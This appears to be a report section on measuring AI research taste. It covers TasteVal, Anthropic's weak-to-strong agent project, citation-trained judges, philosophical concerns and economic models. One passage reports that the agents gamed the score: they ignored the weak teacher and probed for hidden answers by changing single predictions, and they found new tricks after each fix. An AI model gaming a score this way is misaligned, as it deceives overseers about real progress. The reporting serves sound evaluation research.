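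Graders who compare proposals blind can at least prefer an idea that no expert has had. But they judge it before anyone has carried it out, and they may reward a proposal for sounding convincing. *rTaste* partly avoids these problems by running the experiments. Each had at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor, which is enough to test a small claim but not to find out whether a line of research was worth years of work. Kanke proposes a more direct comparison, in which agents and human researchers each get the same fixed budget and choose which experiments to spend it on.

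## Can AI steer the research once the problem is set?

The fixed-budget comparison Kanke proposed is easier to run if somebody else picks the problem and decides how to score the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) ran one on eight AI research problems. It tested experimental taste rather than problem choice, and the best model used its budget better than the human experts did.

### Separating judgement from coding

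A good programmer can get decent results from mediocre ideas, so Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The *Researcher*, which is the model under test, chooses an experiment and describes it in words. The *Coder*, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (an Nvidia chip common in AI research), and reports the numbers without interpreting them. The Researcher reads the report and describes the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours of the chip's time or 120 hours have passed.

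Two other AI models enforce the split. One rejects descriptions that contain code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other rejects reports in which the Coder suggests what to try next. The split doesn't seem to hide much ability, since Opus 4.8 scored about the same when it did both jobs as a single agent as when it directed a separate Coder.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but they published one they decided not to use. The Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, including cookie notices and spam, and selects 500 million of them for training a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts good-quality text in each language. Every language counts equally, although the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of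 Zulu. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share with no filtering, as a baseline for later experiments. The Researcher then has to decide how to spend its remaining hours, such as on removing junk or on changing how often the Zulu text repeats.

The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same Coder and the same budget, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

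### The compute multiplier

Their main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing power an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the computing power the model needs. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2x. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, the article that introduced *TastyBench*, gives the reasoning behind such measures, which is that a model learns more from the same computing power if it picks the right experiments. Doubling a laboratory's experimental taste should then have the same effect as halving the time every experiment takes.

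Two runs rarely end on the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower final score. If the expert's score is lower, they divide the expert's full 40 hours by the time the model took to pass it. This works badly for models far above or below the experts, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, then convert the results into human units.

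The table shows some of the results. The final score is on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best human attempt gets 1.

| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Best human attempts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
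| Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

Of the three newest models here, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. The intervals are wide mainly because there are few tasks, and a model's multiplier often differs by a factor of ten or more between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0).

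The comparison with people isn't quite even. It favours the experts by setting the best of at least two human attempts against the average of six runs by the model. But the experts also had to get used to working through a Coder. The monitor rejected about six proposals in the average human run, mostly for being too vague, and about one proposal in every two runs by Opus 5.5. Rejected proposals used no chip time, and the experts made fewer of them with practice.

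The models are much cheaper than experts. The average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, whose salary made up most of that cost. For the price of one human attempt, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about thirty times and keep the best result.

Final scores have improved much more slowly than the multiplier, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no clear acceleration. The two measures can differ because progress slows down during a run. A multiplier of 2.3 is roughly equivalent to matching the expert's final score after 17 of the 40 hours, but with all 40 hours Opus 5.5 got only 14% further than the expert. A laboratory could therefore match its experts with less than half the computing, but if it used its full budget to get the best result, it could expect a gain closer to 14%.

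### What the models are good at

The models won, but they worked differently from the strongest experts. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, those experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom gave up on an idea halfway, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

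Recent models are better at making progress late in a run. After the first 30 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved on their best solution, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 tended to settle on their first workable solution and adjust its settings.

Models have improved more slowly at forecasting. Jaffe and Sherburn gave them 1,173 experiments from the earlier runs, along with the results that came before each one, and had them predict the next score. The simplest forecast is that the score will stay the same, and random variation between training runs limits how accurate any forecast can be. Models have closed about half the gap between that simple forecast's accuracy and the limit, and on the current trend they would not close 90% of it until October 2030. The fast rise in the multiplier therefore probably comes more from how models respond to results than from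 predicting them.

Letting a model think for longer may help too. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. It read more widely, wrote down predictions before seeing results and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as without this requirement, and it cost 53% more, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

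None of this involved much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions as *tuned* (following an existing recipe), *composed* (combining published components in a new way), *modified* (changing the structure of at least one component) or *invented* (containing a component that did not exist in the literature). None of the submissions fell into the invented category, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, including the experiments that failed.

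But the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to make invention worthwhile, so we can't tell from this result whether people would be more inventive than models over a longer project. The result does mean that the rapid progress since December 2025 has come from tuning and recombining known methods, and that progress may slow if these run out.

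### When nobody supplies the score

In TasteVal, the Researcher can get a validation score for its solution at any time, typically in less than ten minutes. The score is based on data similar to the hidden test data. Researchers at AI companies usually have to build their own measure of progress, which is often flawed.

To see how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule and the validation data in versions of four tasks. The Researcher knew only that someone would score its submission. Both models' multipliers roughly halved, Opus 5.0's from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The drops also overstate how far the models fell behind people, because the experts had the scoring rule when they did these tasks and would presumably have done worse without it.

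Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a held-out part of its training data, and those scores often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data looked like. Deciding how to measure success is closer to choosing a problem than most of what TasteVal covers, and the newer model at least had a better approach to it.

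### The next step in real research sessions

Anthropic tested a similar skill on its own researchers' work. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of these sessions, the researcher at some point chose a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

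The judge preferred the suggestion of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, 64% of the time.

The second figure doesn't by itself show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. A decent club player could often suggest a better move than a chess champion if we looked only at positions where the champion blundered. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

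How well a model would do over a whole session depends on how common detours and strong decisions are, which Anthropic doesn't report. If one decision in ten were a detour and the rest were strong, a model with these success rates would have the better suggestion about 24% of the time. It would have the better suggestion more than half the time only if detours made up more than two-thirds of decisions. These estimates are rough because real sessions also contain many moments that are neither.

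The 20% alone is misleading in the opposite direction, because Anthropic picked those moments for how well the human had done, so neither set is a fair sample. The change from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments, but with only 129 of them, each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine points.

Another weakness is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge knew what happened after the researcher's choice but had to guess what would have happened with the alternative. A suggestion may look better than a known detour simply because nobody tried it and found its problems. In TasteVal, by contrast, the Coder runs every experiment it can, and a bad idea uses up part of the Researcher's budget.

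A model that spots some detours could still help a researcher who makes the final decision, if she can tell when to defer to it.

### Nine agents on one problem

Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak supervision is a larger test of steering. People chose the problem, and AI agents designed the experiments. The problem stands in for one that may arise if AI becomes smarter than the people overseeing it. A small, weak model labels some training data, making mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Ideally, the stronger model ends up better than the weak one.

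The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the best possible score is 80%, the method has recovered three-quarters of the gap between the teacher's score and the best possible one.

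In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used data on which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, and recovered 97%. The agents' work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

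The people were tuning existing methods, probably for about a hundred working hours in total, while the agents had much more time and could try anything. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on that particular data. Their methods' results on other data are therefore a better guide to their value. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, which was still double the human result. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding results worse.

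Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, and the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied the method poorly. They also tried only this one, which had recovered 78% of the gap on the original data, and not the one that had recovered 97%. But they found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data at hand.

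People steered the research more than the headline result suggests. They assigned each agent a different starting direction, such as reweighting the data. The directions were vague, but without them the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the two researchers. More detailed instructions did harm. When people prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents stopped running small tests of an idea before committing to it.

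People also had to watch for cheating. On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right and ignored the teacher. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but only because they knew what the score was meant to measure.

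Anthropic concludes that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. Agents that can run many quick experiments might happen on what a researcher with excellent taste would have tried first. Trying many ideas was practical in this project because each training run took less than two hours, but it would not be if each run needed a month on thousands of chips. TasteVal also limits trial and error, since each wasted experiment uses up part of a fixed budget. Volume also helps only if something can reliably pick out the good results, which is why Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing evaluations.

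### From a multiplier to a forecast

Forecasters care about experimental taste because it could help AI improve itself. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives one of the more detailed forecasts of this self-improvement. In its model, AI automates coding first and then research taste, which includes setting directions as well as choosing experiments and learning from them. By then, the supply of computing for experiments limits progress more than coding does, so better taste becomes the main way to speed up research.

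The central question is whether improvements in taste can speed up further improvements in taste. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software. In the model, its growth rate is proportional to *R*/*S*^β, where *R* is research effort and β measures how much harder further progress becomes as software improves. Research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments. If hardware and the number of experiments stay fixed, and taste grows in proportion to *S*^*m*, the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(*m* − β). When *m* is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, which the forecasters call a "taste-only singularity". When *m* is smaller, each doubling takes longer.

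Until TasteVal, forecasters had to set *m* largely by judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced one such guess with their own measurement. They plotted the compute multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, and found that it had doubled every 4.6 points on the index since December 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people who built the AI Futures Model, had assumed about 8 points. Over 10,000 simulations with his other assumptions unchanged, the substitution had these effects:

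| | Kokotajlo's estimate | With the TasteVal trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Superintelligence here means an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as the best humans outperform the median professional.

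Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that a trend measured over less than a year will continue. It also assumes that taste improves as fast at a leading AI company, where thousands of chips run in parallel, as it does on one chip with a quick and reliable score. And it assumes that the parts of taste TasteVal leaves out, including problem choice, improve as fast as the parts it measures. If problem choice improves more slowly, the new figures overstate the speed-up.

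The measurement is also less precise than the table suggests. TasteVal gives forecasters a reason to predict faster progress, but its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original guess of 8. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* warns that many of the model's other inputs are intuitive guesses.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran a similar exercise with an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, and here the result depended on how much work people still did. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress in algorithms would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues think plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about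 30% of spending.

### Why steering may improve faster than problem choice

A TasteVal run typically takes a model two days, costs a few hundred dollars and produces a numerical result. An AI company could run thousands of similar tasks and train its models on the results. Jaffe and Sherburn think companies may not yet be training directly for experimental taste, in which case the recent gains are a by-product of general improvement and training for it deliberately could speed them up.

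Problem choice offers much less to train on. Baig and colleagues point out that progress on many AI safety questions can't be measured automatically, so they had to rely on experts who often disagreed. Anthropic chose weak supervision for its agents because that problem has a single objective score, and it acknowledges that most problems in the field are less clear-cut.

Zhong and colleagues found that their agents came closer to human researchers on broad directions than on concrete approaches. This may not contradict the TasteVal results, because those agents only wrote proposals and never ran experiments, so they had no chance to drop an approach that failed. The models in TasteVal had up to 40 hours of results to learn from, and much of their success may come from changing their approach in response.

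The advantage will shrink as experiments get larger. If a company can test an idea only by training a large model for months, it gets as little feedback on its choice of experiment as on its choice of problem. But progress in steering could eventually spread to tasks that are hard to score. Anthropic hopes that good methods of weak supervision would help train agents on such tasks, and gives planning research projects as an example.

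Alon describes switching to a better problem partway through a project, and tests like TasteVal don't measure this either. A Researcher in TasteVal that noticed a better problem and spent its hours on it would get a lower score.

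## Is there a right answer to which problem matters, and can a machine learn it?

Training a model to choose research problems requires some measure of which choices were good. Every TasteVal run ends with a score that could serve this purpose. Research problems have no such score, but research communities leave records of what they valued, such as citations and journals' decisions to accept or reject papers. In 2026 two teams trained models on these records, and the models learned to predict the communities' judgments. It is less clear that a model that can predict what a field will approve of can also identify which problems matter.

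### Training on past verdicts

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They equate a paper's potential impact with the total number of citations it is expected to collect over all future years. Nobody can observe that total, so they used the citations that papers had already received instead. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other.

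A model called the Scientific Judge read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and predicted which paper had more citations. Reinforcement learning gave it a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the tests it saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. These are the results for the most accurate version:

| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
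|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers published up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers published in 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention that papers received online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Another version trained only on computer science papers still improved on physics and mathematics. But GPT-5.4, a general model without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test. With 1,000 pairs, a one-point lead could easily be chance, so a strong general model may already be able to do most of what the judge learned to do.

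Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train a second model to propose ideas. For each paper, the model wrote several follow-up ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three AI graders preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. However, a model trained the same way with a judge that had not been trained on citations still won 73% of the time, so citations explain only part of the improvement. Nobody has carried out the ideas to see whether they work.

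Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used publication decisions instead of citations because, they argue, citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on a journal's prestige and the authors' networks. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". They then reduced articles published after June 2025 to short pitches that gave the research question and its theoretical framing but not the methods, results, authors or journal. A model had to name the journal's tier from the pitch, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

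After training on a few thousand older examples from a field, the best model's accuracy on pitches ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Without such training, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 34.3% across the eight fields and GPT-5.5 averaged 30.9%. In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The average expert was right 36.2% of the time, and the experts' majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties. The best trained model scored 59.2%.

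The editors were at a disadvantage, since they normally read whole papers and the model had trained on 4,479 labelled examples of this task. General models also did much better when they only had to pick which of two pitches came from the higher tier. GPT-4.1 got 76.0% of these comparisons right before training and 84.3% after, so its main weakness seems to have been in placing the lines between tiers where the field does. Other general models rated pitches too generously. Six of the eleven that Gong and colleagues tested in management never rated a pitch "limited".

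### One more capability?

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be just another capability that models will acquire in time, and there is some support for this. Jaffe and Sherburn measured rapid progress in experimental taste, and Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with researchers at judging proposals.

But models have improved fastest in areas such as mathematics and coding, where somebody could usually check the answers. Gong and colleagues found little sign that general progress or longer reasoning helps models judge pitches. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse when it reasoned at length (31.2%) than when it answered directly (32.3%). Yet training small models for all eight fields took 72 hours on a single chip and cost about $80 in fees. This suggests that a lack of the right examples held models back more than a lack of intelligence.

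How a model is trained may also matter. In management, Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason before answering. It scored only 40.3%, well below the models that simply learned to match pitches with tiers. Gong and colleagues suggest that taste is hard to put into words. Tong and colleagues succeeded with reinforcement learning and reasoning, though on an easier task with far more data.

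Models can also learn the wrong lesson from examples. When Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' earlier preferences, only some models improved, and they often relied on crude rules such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Anthropic's argument is plausible for any judgement that people have recorded often enough, but it doesn't establish whether the recorded judgements were good.

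### Approval and merit

Researchers have to choose a problem before anyone knows the result. The Scientific Judge read abstracts, which usually report what the researchers found. Gong and colleagues removed the results, which makes their test more realistic. But both teams trained their models only on published papers, so the models learned nothing about projects that failed or that nobody attempted.

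In one of its correct answers, the Scientific Judge compared two AI papers published a week apart in July 2025, one about an optimisation algorithm and the other about generating instructions to use as training data. It chose the first, partly because methods for generating data change quickly while optimisation algorithms stay in use. This is a sensible forecast of which paper other researchers will need to cite, but it is little evidence of whether either project was a good use of its team's time.

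Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic and, separately, papers on closely matched topics, to test whether the judge had learned only whose papers are famous or which broad topics are popular. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the judge had learned more than that. They also see its success in predicting peer-review scores and online attention as evidence of general scientific judgement. But a model trained on citations that predicts online attention just as well may mostly have learned what attracts attention.

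Because untrained models didn't do well, Gong and colleagues argue that their trained models didn't rely on surface cues either. But nobody had shown the untrained models which phrases and topics go with which tier, so their results don't rule that out. Shortening the pitches was a better test. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it must have depended heavily on details that the short versions left out.

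Past verdicts also go out of date. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model with newer examples. The version without the newer examples rated too many pitches "exceptional", which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards. They also warn that their models may inherit reviewers' known preference for incremental work and established approaches. They propose using the models only to sort submissions, with people reviewing the uncertain cases.

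### Khosrowi's four concerns

In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi discusses systems that predict discoveries or recommend what to study. A line of inquiry is "pursuitworthy" if it deserves to be pursued. One of the systems, SciMuse, generated research ideas that 110 research group leaders rated for interest. They gave nearly a quarter of the ideas 4 or 5 out of 5, and the developers then trained models to predict such ratings for new ideas. Khosrowi raises four concerns about letting such systems choose research goals.

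**Predictions can make themselves true.** If an economic model predicts that a bank will run short of cash, customers may withdraw their money and cause the shortage. Similarly, suppose two topics are equally promising and a large funder backs the one a model recommends. More people will work on that topic and cite one another, so the model will look right even if the other topic would have done as well. Khosrowi separates the possible effects by asking which discoveries people would reach with the system and which without it:

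| | Worth pursuing | Not worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|
| Reached either way | Acceleration | Acceleration |
| Reached only with the system | Expansion | Misdirection |
| Reached only without it | Foreclosure | Prevention |

Tests on past papers cover only the top row, because people wrote all of those papers without the system's advice. Human funders also influence the outcomes they predict, but a popular system could do so in thousands of laboratories at once. This is mainly a measurement problem. A funder could reduce it by using the model to choose some grants and a lottery to choose others, then comparing the results, though it would still need a way to recognise a good result.

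**It is often unclear what the system predicts.** Two ideas may be combined in a future paper because they fit well, or because money is available and the right people know each other. A system that predicts the paper accurately has to take all of this into account. Khosrowi warns against inferring that research is good because it is likely, a version of the naturalistic fallacy (inferring what ought to be from what is). The concern applies directly to the Scientific Judge, since Tong and colleagues define impact as citations. It would apply less to a model that predicted whether a finding would replicate or a treatment would help patients, because a funder could explain why it wanted those outcomes. However, training could not start until the outcomes were known.

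**The system may be too conservative.** Khosrowi doubts that a model trained on existing literature will suggest new ways of thinking about a subject, and worries that scientists who rely on the same few systems will converge on similar projects. The mathematical results of 2026 strengthen the case that machines can find something new, but people had posed most of the problems involved. How conservative a system is also depends on its design. Khosrowi describes one for materials science and biomedicine that models which researchers know about which materials and who has worked with whom, so it can look for hypotheses that people are unlikely to think of. Its developers report that these hypotheses did better than published discoveries. But an idea that people are unlikely to have isn't necessarily good, so the system also needs a separate standard for what is worth pursuing.

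**The choice depends on values.** Deciding which diseases to study, or how much effort to spend on climate change, involves social and moral priorities. Khosrowi argues that researchers often discover what they care about along the way. Questions about fairness in machine learning, for example, arose only as the field developed. This makes it hard for people to set the values first and then have the system find the best research given those values. People in a hurry for publications or grants may also accept the system's recommendation without examining the values behind it.

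Khosrowi adds that existing systems mostly don't let people state their values, though Google's Co-Scientist is a partial exception. That part of the concern has weakened, because anyone can now give a language model a paragraph of priorities. The rest of the concern is harder to answer, because a laboratory could revisit its priorities every few months only if its staff still understood the research well enough to see what was at stake.

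### When experts disagree

All of this assumes that some problems really are better than others. David Hume argued that a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and Tong and colleagues cite him to defend using a community's citations. In research, however, qualified judges rarely agree. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. For the 48 management experts it was 0.047, and Gong and colleagues cite an average of 0.17 from 48 earlier studies of journal reviewers.

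Agreement can be low even when there is a right answer. Suppose one of two proposals really is better, and each reviewer independently recognises it 60% of the time. Two reviewers will then agree in only 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 50% if they guessed at random. Yet a majority of 25 such reviewers would be right about 85% of the time. A study would need a few thousand comparisons to tell 52% from 50%, so the roughly even split among researchers in TASTE before discussion is compatible with there being a right answer or there being none.

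Pooling opinions is one way to test whether reviewers share some signal, because it should help only if they do. In management it did help. Gong and colleagues also asked 174 junior researchers, who were right 31.7% of the time individually and 40.8% by majority vote, again leaving out ties. The experts also agreed more about the order of the pitches than about their exact tiers. But even with around 21 votes on each pitch, the juniors got most of them wrong, so their errors can't all be independent. Some of what determines a journal's tier may not be in the pitch, and reviewers may share some of the same mistakes.

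Discussion is another way to remove noise. But in TASTE, agreement rose after discussion only for judgements that researchers then felt strongly confident in, so the evidence that disagreement is mostly noise is limited.

There is better evidence of a shared standard in a study that trained models on one person's taste at a time. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, had two PhD researchers and three AI models each rate 2,000 research ideas. They trained a separate model on each set of ratings and tested whether it could tell which of two ideas a given researcher preferred:

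| Source of the training ratings | Agreement with researcher 1 | Agreement with researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 77% | 75% |
| Researcher 2 | 75% | 80% |
| The three AI models | 54–67% | 46–62% |

A model that had learned one researcher's taste predicted the second researcher's almost as well, as we would expect if people's tastes are mostly shared and partly personal. The AI raters seem to have had a different taste, and a model that learned from one of them predicted the second researcher's preferences worse than chance. However, there were only two human raters, and the test left out pairs that the researcher had rated equally. Even if all researchers agreed on a standard, it could be a prejudice they have in common.

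### Does it matter who asks the question?

The human graders in SnyderBench didn't consistently agree on which questions were better, so Hall and Myers suggest that "quality" may give AI no clear target. They wonder whether a good research question is a "relational good", which people value because a person made it. They take the idea from the economist Alex Imas, who argues in *What will be scarce?* that the human element is part of the value of some goods and services. When people bid for art prints in an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-generated one.

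An art print is a poor model for most research. Part of a print's appeal is that other people can't have it, whereas a scientific result usually becomes more useful as more people learn about it. A patient who recovers because of a new drug has no reason to care whether a person or an AI first thought of the target. The comparison is more plausible in the humanities and parts of social science, where a question may matter because it belongs to a conversation among people about how they should live or govern themselves.

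The SnyderBench results don't offer much support for it either. Graders judged the proposals without knowing who wrote them, so human origin could have influenced them only if they guessed it. If they guessed correctly and valued human questions more, they should have agreed with one another more often. A direct test would be to show everyone the same question, telling half of them that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did. Even if the first group rated it higher, that could be prejudice against AI.

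A question's importance can also depend on who endorses it. Khosrowi describes, without taking a position, the view that a discovery is significant only because people played the right part in deciding that it was. On this view, an AI could think of every question, as long as people decided which ones mattered. People would still have to decide however good the AI's taste became, although they might come to approve whatever it suggested.

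### What forecasts can settle

Better information could settle many of the disagreements in TASTE, and a machine might well provide it. But that information could not determine whether a funder should help many people who are slightly ill or a few who are dying.

Machines can learn values as well as facts, in the sense that they can predict what a person or group would choose, as *TIGER* does for individual researchers. But judges trained on different groups' choices would differ. A judge trained on the commercial medical trials that Crowe and colleagues examined would favour drugs, while one trained on the patients' and clinicians' priorities would favour exercise, psychological therapies and social care. Even if each predicted its own group's choices perfectly, a public funder could not tell from either group's record which judge to use.

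Some philosophers think even the question of whose interests should count, and how much, has a right answer. If so, a machine might find it by reasoning. It couldn't learn it the way the Scientific Judge learned about citations, from 720,341 pairs of examples, because nobody has a comparable set of cases in which the right answer is known.

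## What is better prioritisation worth?

Once people agree on what counts as success, a better forecast of which projects will succeed can save them a lot of time and money. How much it saves depends on what they do with it. A drug team gains little from an excellent list of molecules if it can't afford to test them, and a field may gain little if every laboratory works on the top-ranked project.

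### Ranking and testing

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model a team deciding which of many possible designs to test. If a drug molecule can include or leave out each of *N* components, there are 2^*N* possible molecules, too many to test them all. A predictive model, which could be a theory, a scientist's intuition or an AI system, gives each molecule a probability of success. The team tests the molecules from most to least likely to succeed, at the same cost per test. It stops when a test succeeds, or when the next molecule's chance of success multiplied by the value of success is less than the cost of testing it.

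Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, 10 of them good, and the team can afford 50 tests. In random order, it will find 0.5 good candidates on average. Now suppose an AI system ranks the candidates and puts half of the good ones in the top 50, evenly spread. The team finds all five of these. With only 10 tests, it finds just one:

| | Random order | AI ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tests | 0.1 | 1 |
| 50 tests | 0.5 | 5 |

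The ranking makes each test ten times as productive for both teams, but it brings 4.5 extra discoveries to the team with 50 tests and only 0.9 to the team with 10. Adding 40 tests brings 4 extra discoveries with the ranking and 0.4 in random order. Agrawal and colleagues therefore warn that laboratories may miss the gains from AI unless they invest heavily in testing capacity.

Where the good candidates rank also matters. If all five had been in the top 10, the team with 10 tests would have found them too. A laboratory that can run only a few projects needs a ranking that is accurate at the very top, where the rankings by Kanke's agents were weak.

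A better ranking can also make a search worth starting. Suppose a good molecule is worth $1 million to the team and a test costs $20,000. A randomly chosen molecule has a 1% chance of being good, so testing it is worth only $10,000, which is less than the test costs. A molecule from the top 50 in the ranking has a 10% chance, so testing it is worth $100,000. If the team tested these one at a time, it would find its first good molecule after eight or nine tests on average, at a cost of about $170,000. Running all 50 tests at once would be faster but would cost $1 million.

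Faster tests help most when a team runs them one at a time, because it has to wait for each result before starting the next. Agrawal and colleagues think policies that move science from slow, simultaneous testing to fast, sequential testing could bring large gains. One way to do this is a "self-driving lab", in which an AI system proposes a candidate, a robot tests it, and the system uses the result to choose the next one. In 2023 Canada awarded one of its largest ever federal research grants to a project of this kind.

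AI has already ranked more candidates than anyone can test. *AI in Science*, by Agrawal and colleagues, describes a system called GNoME that assessed more than two million possible crystal structures and identified 380,000 as stable. A laboratory that made and tested ten a day would need over a century to test them all. Agrawal and colleagues also cite a study by Cavalli of laboratories that specialise in protein structure, which hired more biologists to validate and interpret predictions after the AI system AlphaFold began to predict these structures.

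The 2023 model starts after somebody has chosen the protein. We can extend it to choosing problems by treating a whole project as one test, but few laboratories can run 50 projects. The basic version also assumes that every success is worth the same and that no rival is searching for the same thing.

### Multiplying the stages

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues extend the analysis from testing designs to the whole research process. Their measure of research productivity, ω, is the number of new ideas per scientist, relative to the stock of existing ideas. They write it as a product:

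ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here α is the chance that a team comes up with a question in a given period, and β measures how well the team searches existing knowledge for an idea that answers it. γ is the chance that a design the team tests will work, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time. A better ranking of molecules raises γ.

Because productivity is the product of the four factors, doubling any one of them doubles productivity. If AI improved all four by 10%, productivity would rise by 46%, since 1.1⁴ is about 1.46. If it made designs ten times as likely to work but halved the speed of testing, productivity would still be five times as high. But if any factor is zero, productivity is zero, which means a team that never has a usable idea gains nothing from faster tests.

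Although Agrawal and colleagues warn repeatedly about bottlenecks, their formula has no ceiling because they assume the team has enough scientists to run every test that its questions and ideas require. Without enough scientists, a team that doubled its supply of questions might only have more tests waiting to be run.

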